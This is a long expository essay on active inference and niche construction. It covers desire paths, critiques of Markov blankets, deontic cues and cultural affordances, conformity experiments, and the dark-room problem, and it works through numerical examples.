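A drawback of niche construction is that organisms can come to depend on the environments they alter. Constant, Clark and colleagues imagine a commuter whose shortcut leaves time for an espresso. She stops buying coffee for her kitchen, and then she needs the shortcut. They see the same pattern over evolutionary time in earthworms, which live on land but have kept kidneys suited to fresh water. Making and inheriting moist burrows may have weakened selection for kidneys that conserve water.

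Constant, Clark and colleagues' boldest example is the use of spices. Most spices have almost no nutritional value, but some kill microbes that make meat dangerous. Cooks generally don't know this and follow the recipe anyway. The researchers therefore argue that the tradition tracks the link between spices, microbes and illness, so no individual cook has to. The recipe does hold more than its users understand. However, they also say that generations of people have filtered such traditions, and this filtering explains why the recipes work against the microbes, since storage alone would have preserved useless recipes just as well.

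Constant, Clark and colleagues treat the symmetry between organism and niche as a modelling analogue. They say that the niche will look as if it learns, but they do not claim that it works like a brain.

### What the ground gets wrong

We can use the desire-path simulation to test how good the analogue is, because it specifies exactly how the ground changes. Bruineberg and colleagues write that, formally, the environment "infers or remembers" the agent's expectations just as the agent does the environment's layout. "Remembers" is closer to the truth. After first visiting a yielding square, the quick learner was more confident that the square was closed, but the visit had made the square more likely to be open. If the ground were inferring the agent's expectations, the square would have become more likely to be closed.

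The ground doesn't predict where the agent will go either. Suppose two yielding squares each started with one count of "closed", and the agent has visited one 90 times and the other 10 times. Judging by its past visits, if the agent next goes to one of these two squares, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will be the less visited one. But the ground makes that square open with a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, only slightly less than the 0.99 for the other square. These probabilities reflect that both squares have had a good deal of traffic, but lose most of the difference between them. Bruineberg and colleagues grant that their environment is merely reactive.

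### A boundary in the model or in the world

Jelle Bruineberg, who led the desire-path paper, later questioned the use of Markov blankets on which the symmetry depends. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 as an aid to calculation. In the paper's example, two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear a burglar alarm. A call from Gloria makes a call from John more likely, but someone who already knows that the alarm is ringing learns nothing more from Gloria's call about whether John will phone. In Pearl's sense, a variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make everything else in the model irrelevant to it. The blanket is a feature of the model rather than of the thing being modelled.

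Friston used the term differently in a 2013 paper on the origins of life. He simulated particles in a fluid, chose the eight most closely connected ones as the inside, and worked out which particles shielded them from the rest. The shielding particles formed a ring that looked like a cell membrane. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues object that the ring depended on the modeller's choices. The network of connections included electrochemical influences but left out the Newtonian forces that also acted on the particles, and a different threshold for what counted as a connection would have changed the network. They accuse much of the later literature of a "reification fallacy", treating part of a description as part of the thing described.

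Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows what can go wrong. A tap from a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick at will, through a command from the brain that acts on the same neurons. In a simple network of these causes, the blanket around the brain's command includes the tap, because the two share an effect. Under the formal rule, the hammer is therefore part of the patient's sensory surface. A modeller can add the tendon and the muscle to the network, but the boundary then depends on how much detail the network includes.

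If the blanket belongs to the model, swapping the labels shows only that a scientist can read the model from either side. We would need a separate reason to think that a lawn infers anything. In an animal, the brain is at least a candidate for where inference happens, and neuroscientists test models of what it computes against recordings of brain activity and eye movements, but a lawn has nothing comparable.

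Some defenders of the theory had already rejected the stronger reading. Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, warn that "active" and "sensory" are potentially misleading names for statistical relations, which can also hold for things that neither act nor sense. The mathematics still holds with this caveat, but "the niche infers the organism" then means little more than that the niche's state depends statistically on what the organism does. Ramstead and colleagues also respond to critics who doubt that societies and ecosystems hold together well enough to have Markov blankets. They suggest that living systems get part of their stability from their niches, which coordinate behaviour over longer times and larger areas. Lasting traces could provide that coordination without the niche inferring anything.

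Other replies appeared as commentaries on the critique. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from a modelling tool. But they think the critique divides interpretations of blankets too sharply, and that these range along a continuum from useful fiction to real boundary. On that view, a cell, which has a membrane, would be a much better candidate for having a real blanket than a park full of walkers. Kiefer and Hohwy also challenge the critique, from a realist position, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*.

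Two commentaries criticize the theory more strongly than the original critique did. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston's version of the blanket, it doesn't support the conclusions that he and his colleagues want to draw from it. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither version of the blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. If so, the symmetry can't show that a notebook is part of its owner's mind, although the notebook may be just as useful.

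### Where the flame is

Most of this literature assumes a blanket and reasons from it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which Ramstead co-wrote, presents an algorithm for detecting blankets in data. At each moment, it labels every part of a system as belonging to an object, its boundary or the environment, and it favours the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole. The labels can move from one part to another, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse, although some critics had said that flames could not have Markov blankets because their material keeps changing.

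After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm usually labelled the burning zone as the object. The variable for the object's interior tracked heat release but was only weakly related to the flame's position, which correlated most strongly with the variable for the environment.

The outside carries information about the object that the inside lacks, but this probably has a simpler explanation than the symmetry. The fuse is burnt behind the flame and unburnt ahead of it, so it records how far the flame has travelled, as a trail records where people have walked. It can be an excellent record without containing any expectation that the flame will arrive.

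The algorithm also found two ways to divide up a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls that knock into each other. Most often it labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. In the other common solution, the still balls were the boundary between an object swinging on one side and an environment swinging on the other, and swapping the labels "object" and "environment" would make no difference. The symmetry that Constant and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it holds between two steel balls as well as between an animal and its niche, so it can't show that either side learns. According to the paper, a blanket indicates only a possible way to split a system in two, and the labels are useful for prediction but have no metaphysical significance.

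### If learning means only storing traces

Most of the account holds even if an environment "learns" only in the sense that it keeps traces of what organisms do. Materials that change slowly still preserve what many brief visitors have in common, young capuchins still find the good stones, and the commuter still depends on her shortcut. The lesson about precision also holds, but as a lesson about speed. When one side changes more slowly, the other has to do most of the adapting.

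If the environment doesn't learn, nothing ensures that the traces will suit those who use them. A learner has a reason to revise a prediction that fails, but the trail across the park stays as it is when the café beyond it closes. It fades only once walkers notice the closure and stop using it, and the grass would grow back whatever their reason for stopping. Adding the organism's free energy to the niche's also stops making sense as a measure of fit, because the niche's term scores a prediction that nobody is making. The organism's own free energy, which Bruineberg and colleagues used, doesn't have this problem.

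The symmetry holds literally where the environment includes other learners. The keeper who opens a gate early for a regular walker will revise his expectations if the walker stops coming, and the walker also has expectations about the keeper. Each is part of the world the other is trying to predict, as with the two songbirds, and both are agents in the ordinary sense.

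## How do shared practices make people predictable to one another?

The walker and the gatekeeper can learn to predict each other because they meet every morning. Most of the people anyone meets in a day are strangers, yet they queue, give way and lower their voices much as expected. Predicting them by reasoning alone would be hard work, because what a driver does at a junction depends on what the other driver will do, which depends on what the other driver expects the first to do, and so on without end. From 2016, researchers at McGill University in Montreal, later joined by Friston, argued that people avoid most of this work because they have learned the same practices and live among things that those practices have shaped.

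### Roads, red lights and shoes

*Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016) starts from the idea that people see things as opportunities for action. Someone who wants coffee sees a full cup as something to drink from, and notices its shape or colour only when something goes wrong, such as the cup breaking. These opportunities, called affordances, depend on both the thing and the abilities of whoever encounters it. For example, a rock is a nutcracker only to an animal that can use it as one. A person can therefore gain a new affordance by altering the surroundings or learning a new skill.

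Some affordances depend on reliable facts about the world, as when a dirt road allows walking, and others depend on convention. A red light is a reason to stop partly because red lights and stopping go together, but also because road users share a rule. Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer call both kinds cultural affordances and take the distinction between them from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke means fire because the two occur together, whereas a word or signal has its meaning because people intend others to recognise it. Only conventional affordances exist because members of a group share expectations, so they are the kind that bears on how people become predictable to one another.

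A guest arrives at a flat and finds eight pairs of shoes beside the door. The guest could walk on the floor in shoes or socks, but taking off one's shoes is appropriate because the people inside expect it, and expect guests to realise that they do. Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer generalise this to social behaviour, proposing that people act as they expect others to expect them to act. A general sense of how a competent member of the group would see the situation is enough, even if the guest doesn't put it into words and the host isn't in the hall.

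The same hall offers different things to different visitors. A courier with a parcel may hardly notice the shoes that a dinner guest sees at once. *Cultural Affordances* uses "landscape" for all the actions a place affords a group, and "field" for the few that engage one individual at a given moment.

### Learning what to notice

Few people remember being taught how to stand in a lift or when to speak in a conversation. Children pick up most of their culture's expectations by about age five, including some that nobody meant to teach them. In studies that Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer cite, young children from minority groups typically preferred members of the dominant group, even though their caregivers did not consciously share that preference.

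Their explanation for this kind of learning is attention. In active inference, attending to a signal means giving it high precision, so that it has more influence on what the agent believes. For a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, the standard rule is

shift in belief = mismatch × signal precision / (signal precision + precision of the old belief)

If the old belief has a precision of 1 and the signal has a precision of 4, the belief moves 80% of the way to what the person observed. If the signal's precision is only 1/4, the belief moves 20% of the way. Two children who have learned to attend to different things can therefore leave the same dinner with different expectations. Adults influence which regularities a child will learn when they point, glance or praise a correct guess. A regime of attention is a socially learned pattern of what to notice and what to ignore.

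"Attention" can also mean deciding where to look, which Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019) distinguish from precision in *Regimes of Expectations*. In their terms, a traffic officer's hand is salient to a driver because the gesture will settle what to do next. Precision then determines how much the gesture changes the driver's beliefs. A group can train its members in where to look or in how much weight to give what they see.

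People also learn what to ignore. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "civil inattention" for the way strangers in a city avert their eyes, avoid conversation and keep from touching one another. Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer point out that this requires attention, since passengers on a crowded train have to keep track of one another to avoid staring. Civil inattention also makes the passengers easier to predict, because a person who doesn't meet anyone's eye is unlikely to start a conversation.

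Adults direct a child's attention according to expectations they already share with each other. The child learns those expectations by attending as directed, and later directs the attention of others. The 2016 paper describes this loop in words and diagrams, without equations.

### The pull of a red light

*Regimes of Expectations* supplies some of the missing mathematics. In active inference, a plan is attractive if it leads to preferred outcomes or if the agent would learn something from it. Constant and colleagues add deontic value, the pull of an action that a cue marks as what one does here. If o is the cue and π is a plan, then, leaving out a constant,

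ln P(π | o) = ln P(o | π) + ln P(π)

This is Bayes' rule applied to plans. The last term is the plan's appeal before the cue appears, which equals −G, the negative of its expected free energy. The term ln P(o | π) is the deontic value, which reflects how strongly the person associates the cue with people carrying out that plan.

A pedestrian reaches a crossing at four in the morning with no cars in sight. Crossing immediately avoids a cold wait, so its expected free energy is, say, 0.8 nats lower than for waiting. Without a traffic light, the pedestrian would cross about seven times in ten. But the light is red, and in the pedestrian's experience it has been red 90% of the times people waited and only 10% of the times they crossed. The red light multiplies the odds of waiting by nine, so the pedestrian now waits four times in five.

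Constant and colleagues write that deontic value does not vary with preferences or with uncertainty about the situation. That is true of the cue's contribution, which is always ln 9, or 2.20 nats, in favour of waiting, but the pedestrian's choice still depends on both because G is in the formula. If the pedestrian is helping a bleeding friend to hospital and crossing is better by 3 nats before the cue is counted, they will cross about seven times in ten despite the light.

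The paper also describes the cue as leading straight to the action, without involving beliefs about the state of the road. *Representation Wars* develops this idea by comparing deontic action to a reflex, with a loop as tight as those in the spinal cord but running through a world that people have built. In its example, a red light makes someone stop, which lets them reach for their phone and check their notifications. The formula does not capture this reflex theory, in which a person acts without weighing outcomes afresh. It treats the cue as one consideration among several, so people should ignore the cue more often when they have more to lose by obeying. If the cue works like a reflex, how much they have to lose should make little difference.

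The theory predicts what someone will do at the empty crossing only once someone has measured the cue's strength in another setting. *Cultural Affordances* uses the crossing to show how a driver may run a red light after inferring that nobody is there to judge. *Regimes of Expectations* uses it to show how a light can guide someone who is alone, and says that the account can explain why some people stop and others do not. The formula allows both outcomes. If the light multiplied the odds of waiting by two instead of nine, the same pedestrian would cross slightly more often than not.

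### Where cues come from

Constant and colleagues argue that people's repeated actions turn ordinary features of their surroundings into deontic cues. They model this with the same kind of counts that represent the ground in the desire-path simulation. Where many people have already acted, the counts are high, so a newcomer has little effect on the cue and has to adapt to it. They think a cue's authority depends on this resistance to change. If pedestrians could turn the light green whenever they wanted to cross, a red light would do little to stop them.

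Traffic lights resist change, but not because of any counts. A timer or a sensor sets the colour, so people waiting at red don't make the next light any more likely to be red. Their waiting maintains the association between red and stopping, which depends on people's behaviour and memories rather than on the light. Shoes at the door fit the model much better, because every guest who complies adds another pair to the cue.

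The formula also leaves out obligation. Constant and colleagues define a deontic cue as one that marks an obligatory social rule, but their equation captures only that a cue and an action go together. People carrying umbrellas are under dark clouds more often than people without them, so by the formula dark clouds have deontic value for carrying an umbrella, even though nobody is obliged to carry one. A rule differs from other regularities in how people react when someone breaks it. One could add other people's disapproval to the agent's preferences, but it would then affect G rather than deontic value.

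### How shoes by the door become a custom

The shoes show the whole loop on a small scale. A guest who knows nothing about the household starts with one count for "shoes off" and one for "shoes on", giving each a probability of 0.5. People who grew up with the custom look down as they enter a home. Someone new to it may walk past the shoes until the host glances at the guest's feet, which teaches the guest where to look. Once the guest notices the eight pairs, the probability of "shoes off" rises to 0.9. The guest then takes off their own shoes, leaving nine pairs for the next arrival to see.

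The host benefits too. A host who gives "shoes off" a probability of 0.9 is as unsurprised by a guest in socks as the walker was by the open path, but the host gets the expected observation through other people's behaviour.

The row of shoes disappears when the party ends. If the host buys a shoe rack and lays a pale carpet, those remain, and even the first guest to arrive at the next party can see that they should take their shoes off. Children who grow up in the flat inherit the rack and the carpet along with the custom, which is an example of ecological inheritance. The carpet also gives the household a new reason to keep the custom, since dirty shoes would stain it.

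Whether such a loop makes people predictable is less clear. In the simplest version, known as Pólya's urn, each guest takes their shoes off with a probability equal to the share of earlier guests who did, starting from one guest who did and one who didn't. Copying in proportion preserves whatever mixture the first few guests happened to produce, so the share eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. At least nine guests in ten would end up doing the same thing in only one household in five.

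A strong custom forms only if guests follow the more common practice more often than its share would suggest. Cultural evolution researchers call this conformist learning. In the extreme case, where every guest does whatever most earlier guests did, the first guest determines the custom permanently. Active inference agents can behave this way if they strongly prefer to match what others do, but that preference then explains much of the result.

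### Inferring what others expect

Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019) combine these ideas into a general account of culture in *Thinking through other minds*. They argue that people learn their group's habits and norms by taking part in practices that direct attention and behaviour. The title is their name for inferring what other people expect, about the world and about how to behave. Their boldest claim is that information from and about other people's expectations is the main source of regularity that humans use to predict and organise behaviour.

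Other people's expectations usually go together with their behaviour, but the two are distinct. A guest could learn that shoes come off in this flat by counting pairs, without considering what the host thinks. The difference appears when people are wrong about one another. Perhaps every guest would prefer to keep their shoes on but assumes that the host would mind. The host doesn't care, but sees the guests in socks, concludes that they like it that way and joins in out of politeness. Everyone then correctly predicts what the others will do but is mistaken about why.

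This arrangement could last for years, because each evening's behaviour confirms the predictions that produced it. But if the host remarks that shoes are fine, the custom may collapse at once. Someone who had relied only on what guests did before would have hundreds of past cases to weigh against one remark, and should hardly change their behaviour. A sudden collapse would therefore be evidence that people were tracking what others expect, as Veissière and colleagues maintain, while a slow decline would suggest that they were mostly tracking what others do.

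Physical surroundings, as well as other people's expectations, make people predictable. Almost everyone who enters a staircase goes up or down, whatever anyone else thinks. To test whether expectations are the main regularity, researchers could measure how much their uncertainty about a person's next action falls when they learn what others expect, and how much it falls when they learn the physical layout. The answer would probably depend on the setting, and differ between a stairwell and a dinner party, for example.

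In 2020 Jared Vasil and colleagues, including Constant, Ramstead and Friston, proposed an active-inference account of communication. They suggest that humans have an evolved prior belief that other people's minds are much like their own, and that humans gather evidence for this belief mainly by communicating. This is self-evidencing between people, because someone who assumes that a listener sees things the same way will talk until the two of them do, which makes the assumption more accurate.

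The gap that a conversation closes can be measured. Before anyone speaks, the host gives "shoes off" a probability of 0.9 and a guest who hasn't noticed the shoes gives it 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their expectations is

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37 nats

This is the extra surprisal that the guest would have on average, compared with the host, if people behaved as the host expects. If the host says that shoes usually come off and the guest adopts that expectation, the extra surprisal falls to zero. The two simulated songbirds reached this kind of agreement by exchanging songs, but they had the same generative model from the start. People have to find out how similar their models are, and they use language partly for that purpose.

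Aligned people can still be wrong, because the divergence is also zero when they share the same mistake. This is one reason people in an echo chamber can feel well informed. People can also be aligned while wanting different things. Two chess opponents have opposed aims but share the expectations that make it possible to play.

### What the commentators objected to

One objection in the twenty-nine commentaries on *Thinking through other minds* was that the title phrase refers to both something people do and a theory about it, which makes the account difficult to challenge. If a child learns a custom by copying movements, without inferring anyone's expectations, the child is a counterexample to the claim that people learn culture by thinking through other minds. But the theory also describes copying as a way of reducing free energy, so a defender could count the same child as evidence for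 it. To avoid this, the theory would have to specify which kinds of learning do not involve inferring expectations, and how often they occur.

Commentators also asked for explicit models in place of a verbal account. In the shoe example, the description "guests copy earlier guests, and this strengthens the custom" fits two different rules. If guests copy each behaviour in proportion to how common it is, they usually remain divided, but if they copy the majority, they become uniform. The description therefore can't explain why one household has a firm custom and another has none. A verbal account also leaves several rates in the loop unspecified, such as how quickly newcomers learn and how long artefacts last.

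The most serious objection is that Bayesian learning and cultural evolution may explain the same facts without the free-energy principle. The guest's move from 0.5 to 0.9 was an ordinary Bayesian update. Conformist learning, which made the custom firm, comes from research on cultural evolution that is decades older than the theory. Even the formula for deontic value is Bayes' rule with a particular prior. The free-energy principle connects these parts and explains why the same agent would learn, explore and alter its surroundings. But the connection could be useful without being true of how people acquire culture, and someone who doubts the principle can still accept the parts.

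*TTOM in action* (2020), the reply by Veissière and colleagues, describes the original aim as partly synthetic, to build an integrative model that could account for the key features of cultural learning. The aim was also prescriptive, to show how researchers could apply tools for explaining brain dynamics to societies and cultures. This is a reasonable defence of the article as a research programme, but it does less to answer the Bayesian objection, since a synthesis can combine sound ideas without showing that the principle joining them is necessary. The combined model would have stronger support if it predicted something that Bayesian learning and conformist copying do not.

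### Conformity in the laboratory

Constant and colleagues call their model "purely theoretical" and say that experiments and simulations will have to establish whether deontic cues cause the social influence seen in the laboratory. The evidence they discuss comes from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

The best-known experiments on conformity are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s. Participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing people working with Asch give an answer that was plainly wrong, and they went along with the majority on about a third of these trials. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later varied the sources of social pressure and found that deference to the group couldn't explain all of the conformity. People also treated the others' answers as evidence about the lines. Constant and colleagues match these two influences to the two established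 parts of a plan's value, the pursuit of preferred outcomes and the search for information. They concede that the experiment does not isolate deontic value, the part their model adds.

A 2012 experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues comes closer to the counting model. Participants compared objects and could see what others had chosen, which improved their performance. But they were more likely to side with the majority only when there were enough other people and when they doubted their own ability. The counting model gives the same pattern. If an unsure person with one count on each side sees three people choose A, the probability they assign to A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a confident person with 2 counts for A and 18 for B sees the same three choices, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.22, and they still choose B. The result supports the view that people weigh social evidence against their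 own, but any Bayesian account of learning would predict it.

Another example, the Ultimatum Game, is harder to connect to the theory. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Chimpanzees accept almost any offer, whereas people often refuse unequal ones. Constant and colleagues attribute this to people's reliance on third parties who support cooperation. But the game has only two players, so they would have to imagine the third party. A dislike of unfair treatment would also explain the refusals.

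The other example is Peter Wason's card task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which ones to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an E on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only 10 to 20% answer correctly alone, but about 80% do when they discuss the problem in groups. People also do better when the rule is about something familiar. Constant and colleagues suggest that other people and familiar settings act as deontic cues that make the reasoning easier. But groups could also do better because one member finds the answer and shows the others why it is right, in which case the others are following an argument rather than a cue.

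None of this tests the most distinctive part of the account, the loop in which people's actions change the cues that later guide them. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that Ulf Toelch and Raymond Dolan had already proposed a similar Bayesian model, in which norms affect how quickly people learn, but Constant and colleagues added the loop. Asch scripted the majority's answers, so nothing a participant did could strengthen or weaken the cue for the next participant. A test would let each participant's choices leave marks for those who follow, and compare the results with those from a group whose marks the experimenter erased. Constant and colleagues planned to simulate agents with different preferences acting on shared surroundings, and then to compare the model with people's behaviour in tasks such as navigating a virtual environment.

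A separate experiment could test deontic value itself. Participants would decide whether to wait at a red light on a screen, knowing that there were no cars, no fines and nobody watching, while the experimenter varied how much money they lost by waiting. If people stop only because the light is evidence of danger or punishment, it should have no effect here. If it acts like a reflex, they should stop whatever the cost. The formula predicts something in between:

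ln(odds of waiting) = ln 9 + G(cross) − G(wait)

The light would still make people more likely to wait, but fewer would wait as the disadvantage of waiting grew. The light would add the same amount to the log-odds of waiting, however large that disadvantage was. That amount, here ln 9, would depend on each person's experience of traffic lights.

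## Why would such an agent not build the dullest world it can?

Paths, customs and traffic lights make the world easier to predict, but an empty room is even more predictable. If an agent acts to reduce surprisal, it seems it should find a dark, silent place and stay there. Philosophers call this the dark-room problem. The philosopher Colin Klein (2018) notes in *What do predictive coders want?* that the mathematician David Mumford had already compared perfect prediction to nirvana in 1992, though he meant it as an observation about the brain, not an objection.

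The problem is more serious for an agent that can build. An animal that finds a dark room will get hungry there, but a builder can stock the room with supplies. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to stay in balance. Someone who wanted only to avoid surprises should be happy to live there and have little reason to build anything else. (An agent that blocked its own senses would have the same low surprisal without changing the world.) Yet people also build theatres, playgrounds and football grounds.

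### An empty football ground

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, set out the standard reply as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that steady input can still be surprising. What a person sees in a dark room hardly varies, but its surprisal depends on that person's model. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, although nothing is happening.

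If a person's model gives an hour of darkness and silence a probability of 0.01, each such hour has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, no matter how many come in a row. For a cave animal whose model gives the same hour a probability of 0.99, the surprisal is 0.01 nats. On this view, each creature builds what suits its own model, so a human would add a window to the dark room, while a cave animal would leave it dark.

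Thornton objected that the reply leaves the choice of model open. He imagined several robot cameras at a football match that all reduce surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink patch appears in the corner of the picture. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects every surface to have a texture, so it wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at. A third recognises the patch as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Unless we specify a robot's model, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do from the fact that it reduces surprise.

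Friston answered that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model had the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark replied that this takes an environment for granted, and that the same wood suits many different animals. Friston's answer helps even less with builders, because they can change the environment too. A simple creature in a bare cave might have as low an average free energy as any other creature. Friston also argued that the world keeps changing, so the creatures that last are those whose models anticipate change. That explains why animals expect some variety, but not why any would build more of it.

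### Two homes

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that agents have a reason to seek variety, because they can keep surprise low over a long period only by learning about the world, even if learning brings more surprises at first. Expected free energy reflects this. It is the sum of a plan's risk and ambiguity, but it also equals how surprising the plan's observations should be, given the agent's preferences, minus how much they should reveal about hidden states (the expected information gain).

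Suppose someone is choosing between two homes. The bare one has no windows, so every day is quiet and there is nothing to find out. The varied one overlooks a square where a market sets up on half of all days, at random. A glance outside each morning shows whether it is a market day, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. The table gives the expected free energy per day for three people with different preferences, each of whom favours the home with the lower total.

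| Preferred probability of a quiet day | Bare home: cost | Varied home: cost − information gain | Favoured home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 | Bare |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.71 − 0.69 = 0.02 | Varied |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 | Varied |

The person in the top row likes quiet enough to favour the bare home even after counting the information. The person in the middle row would favour the bare home without counting the information, but favours the varied home once it is included. The person in the bottom row likes markets and would favour the varied home even if they learned nothing there.

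Curiosity may not be a lasting reason to stay in the varied home. If the market kept to a weekly timetable, the person in the middle row would soon learn it. The information gain would then fall to zero, and the bare home would be better again, at 0.51 against 0.71. If the market stayed random, the gain would continue, but a lamp that switched on at random would provide just as much information in the bare home.

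People also seek out experiences that teach them very little. Sun and Firestone cite a person rereading a cherished poem and a terminally ill patient finally taking an exciting trip. They also ask whether agents are supposed to reduce surprise over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, since a theory that leaves the period open could fit almost any behaviour. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster rides in detail.

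### Where the preferences come from

In the table, changing one number in the preferences reversed the choice. Klein and other critics object that the explanation then depends mostly on the preferences, which the theory assumes without explaining. Clark (2017) acknowledges in *A nice surprise?* that a formal proof from 1981 shows that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs.

Hunger doesn't explain why such an agent would leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's remark that someone lying in a dark room could predict the course of their hunger perfectly well, since it gets steadily worse until they die. Being able to predict hunger doesn't give them a reason to eat. A defender can reply that people leave dark rooms because they expect themselves to, but the same kind of expectation would explain staying. Sun and Firestone compare this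 to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky objected that one could say the same of anything people do, so it explains nothing. Likewise, saying that people build theatres because they expect to live near theatres adds little to saying that they build them because they like them.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that the theory can explain where preferences come from. They treat a preference as an optimistic prediction with high precision. Some of these predictions are innate, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar, which persists even in a famine. Others gain precision as people form habits or adopt the expectations of parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld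 (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call predictions with this kind of priority "first priors".

This account could explain why someone who grew up beside a market likes market days. It explains less about how a preference starts, because parents can pass on only what they already expect, and natural selection explains innate preferences. In the unpublished note *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds that a model can reproduce behaviour exactly without containing the mechanism that produces it.

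Klein has also argued that predictions cannot serve as desires, an argument that Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) summarise in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. If "I drink when I'm thirsty" is a prediction that makes people drink, they must be unable to give it up. Otherwise they would learn from a long thirst that they don't drink. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to be able to give it up. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need exceptions for nearly every situation people might meet. It is simpler to suppose that people keep their beliefs about themselves and stop wanting the water.

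Junker and colleagues think that the version of the theory that uses expected free energy already allows this, because it keeps an agent's predictions separate from its preferences. This separation also explains a case that Sun and Firestone raise, in which someone who expects to drink too much on a night out asks friends to prevent it. If all predictions worked like desires, this prediction would make the person drink more. With a separate preference, the person can act to make the prediction false.

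The drawback, according to Junker and colleagues, is that proponents of the theory can no longer claim it replaces desires with predictions. This seems acceptable for niche construction, because the theory can still describe how an agent with given preferences will alter its surroundings. Someone still has to find out what those preferences are.

### Games, pianos and horror films

Clark doubts that any purely informational goal could account for people's taste for novelty. He argues that for any such goal, some trivial environment would satisfy it. An agent that wanted to make as many successful predictions as possible could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into ever larger patterns and learning what came next. One that wanted to keep improving could sit in a dark room with a screen showing endless simple puzzles.

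People rarely end up in a dull world. Clark attributes this to their surroundings, which earlier people filled with books, paintings, theories and games that keep giving them new things to predict. A pianist may learn to predict a complex melody, but the musical tradition goes on producing others. By adding to this stock, people "move the goalposts" for their own learning. Galleries and laboratories are good examples, since galleries change their exhibitions and laboratories produce results that nobody could have predicted with confidence. This kind of niche construction makes the world harder to predict, at least for a while.

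This explains why people who grow up among games and laboratories keep exploring, but it explains less well why anyone built the first ones. People may have done so partly because of an innate preference for moderate predictability. Clark cites experiments in which Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months. The infants were most likely to look away when a sequence was either very predictable or very unpredictable. A species with that tendency would have some reason to make toys and games before it had any tradition of doing so.

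In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) simulated the effect of changing surroundings. Agents started in the middle of a 100-by-100 grid with 250 rewards scattered over it, and had to reach the edge while collecting rewards along the way. Each agent could see only adjacent squares and planned one move ahead. When the rewards stayed put, 99 of the 100 agents moved in a single direction all the way. They took about 50 steps on average and collected about three rewards. When the researchers reshuffled the rewards at every step, the agents took more varied routes, but needed about 63 steps and collected only 2.4 rewards. Only one of these agents took a varied route and still reached the edge in 50 steps with three rewards.

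Constant and colleagues conclude that agents leave dark rooms because they themselves add things to the environment that motivate exploration. In the simulation, however, the researchers moved the rewards. The results show that behaviour can become more varied when surroundings change, usually with some drawback, but the agents had no way to choose or build changing surroundings.

An agent might avoid building a dull world if it preferred making progress to having little left to learn. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that people favour rich environments partly because they expect their prediction errors to fall there. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* applies a similar idea to curiosity and play, proposing that organisms are surprised when their errors are not falling fast enough. A child who learns a new game might go from 2 nats of surprisal per move to 0.5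 in an hour, while a child in an empty room stays at 0.1. The room is less surprising throughout, but the child makes progress only in the game. Once the game becomes easy, progress stops, so the child changes the rules or invents another game.

Horror films and rollercoasters might appeal for a similar reason. They raise surprise sharply and then let it fall, while people know they are safe. But solving a crossword also reduces prediction errors, so this can't be the whole reason some people want to be frightened. Clark's endless supply of puzzles would also satisfy someone with a preference for progress, unless they cared what the puzzles were about.

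### The same hall, a different concert

If agents have preferences and curiosity, a predictable world need not be a simple one. Suppose a concertgoer's preferences assign a probability of 0.1 to a piece they know by heart and split the other 0.9 equally among fifty unfamiliar pieces. One hall plays the familiar piece every week, so the concertgoer knows exactly what they will hear, but the risk is 2.30 nats. Another hall picks one of the fifty unfamiliar pieces at random. Uncertainty about the programme is then ln 50, or 3.91 nats, but the risk is only 0.11 nats because the range of possible pieces closely matches the range the concertgoer prefers. Ambiguity adds nothing as long as they can hear clearly which piece it is.

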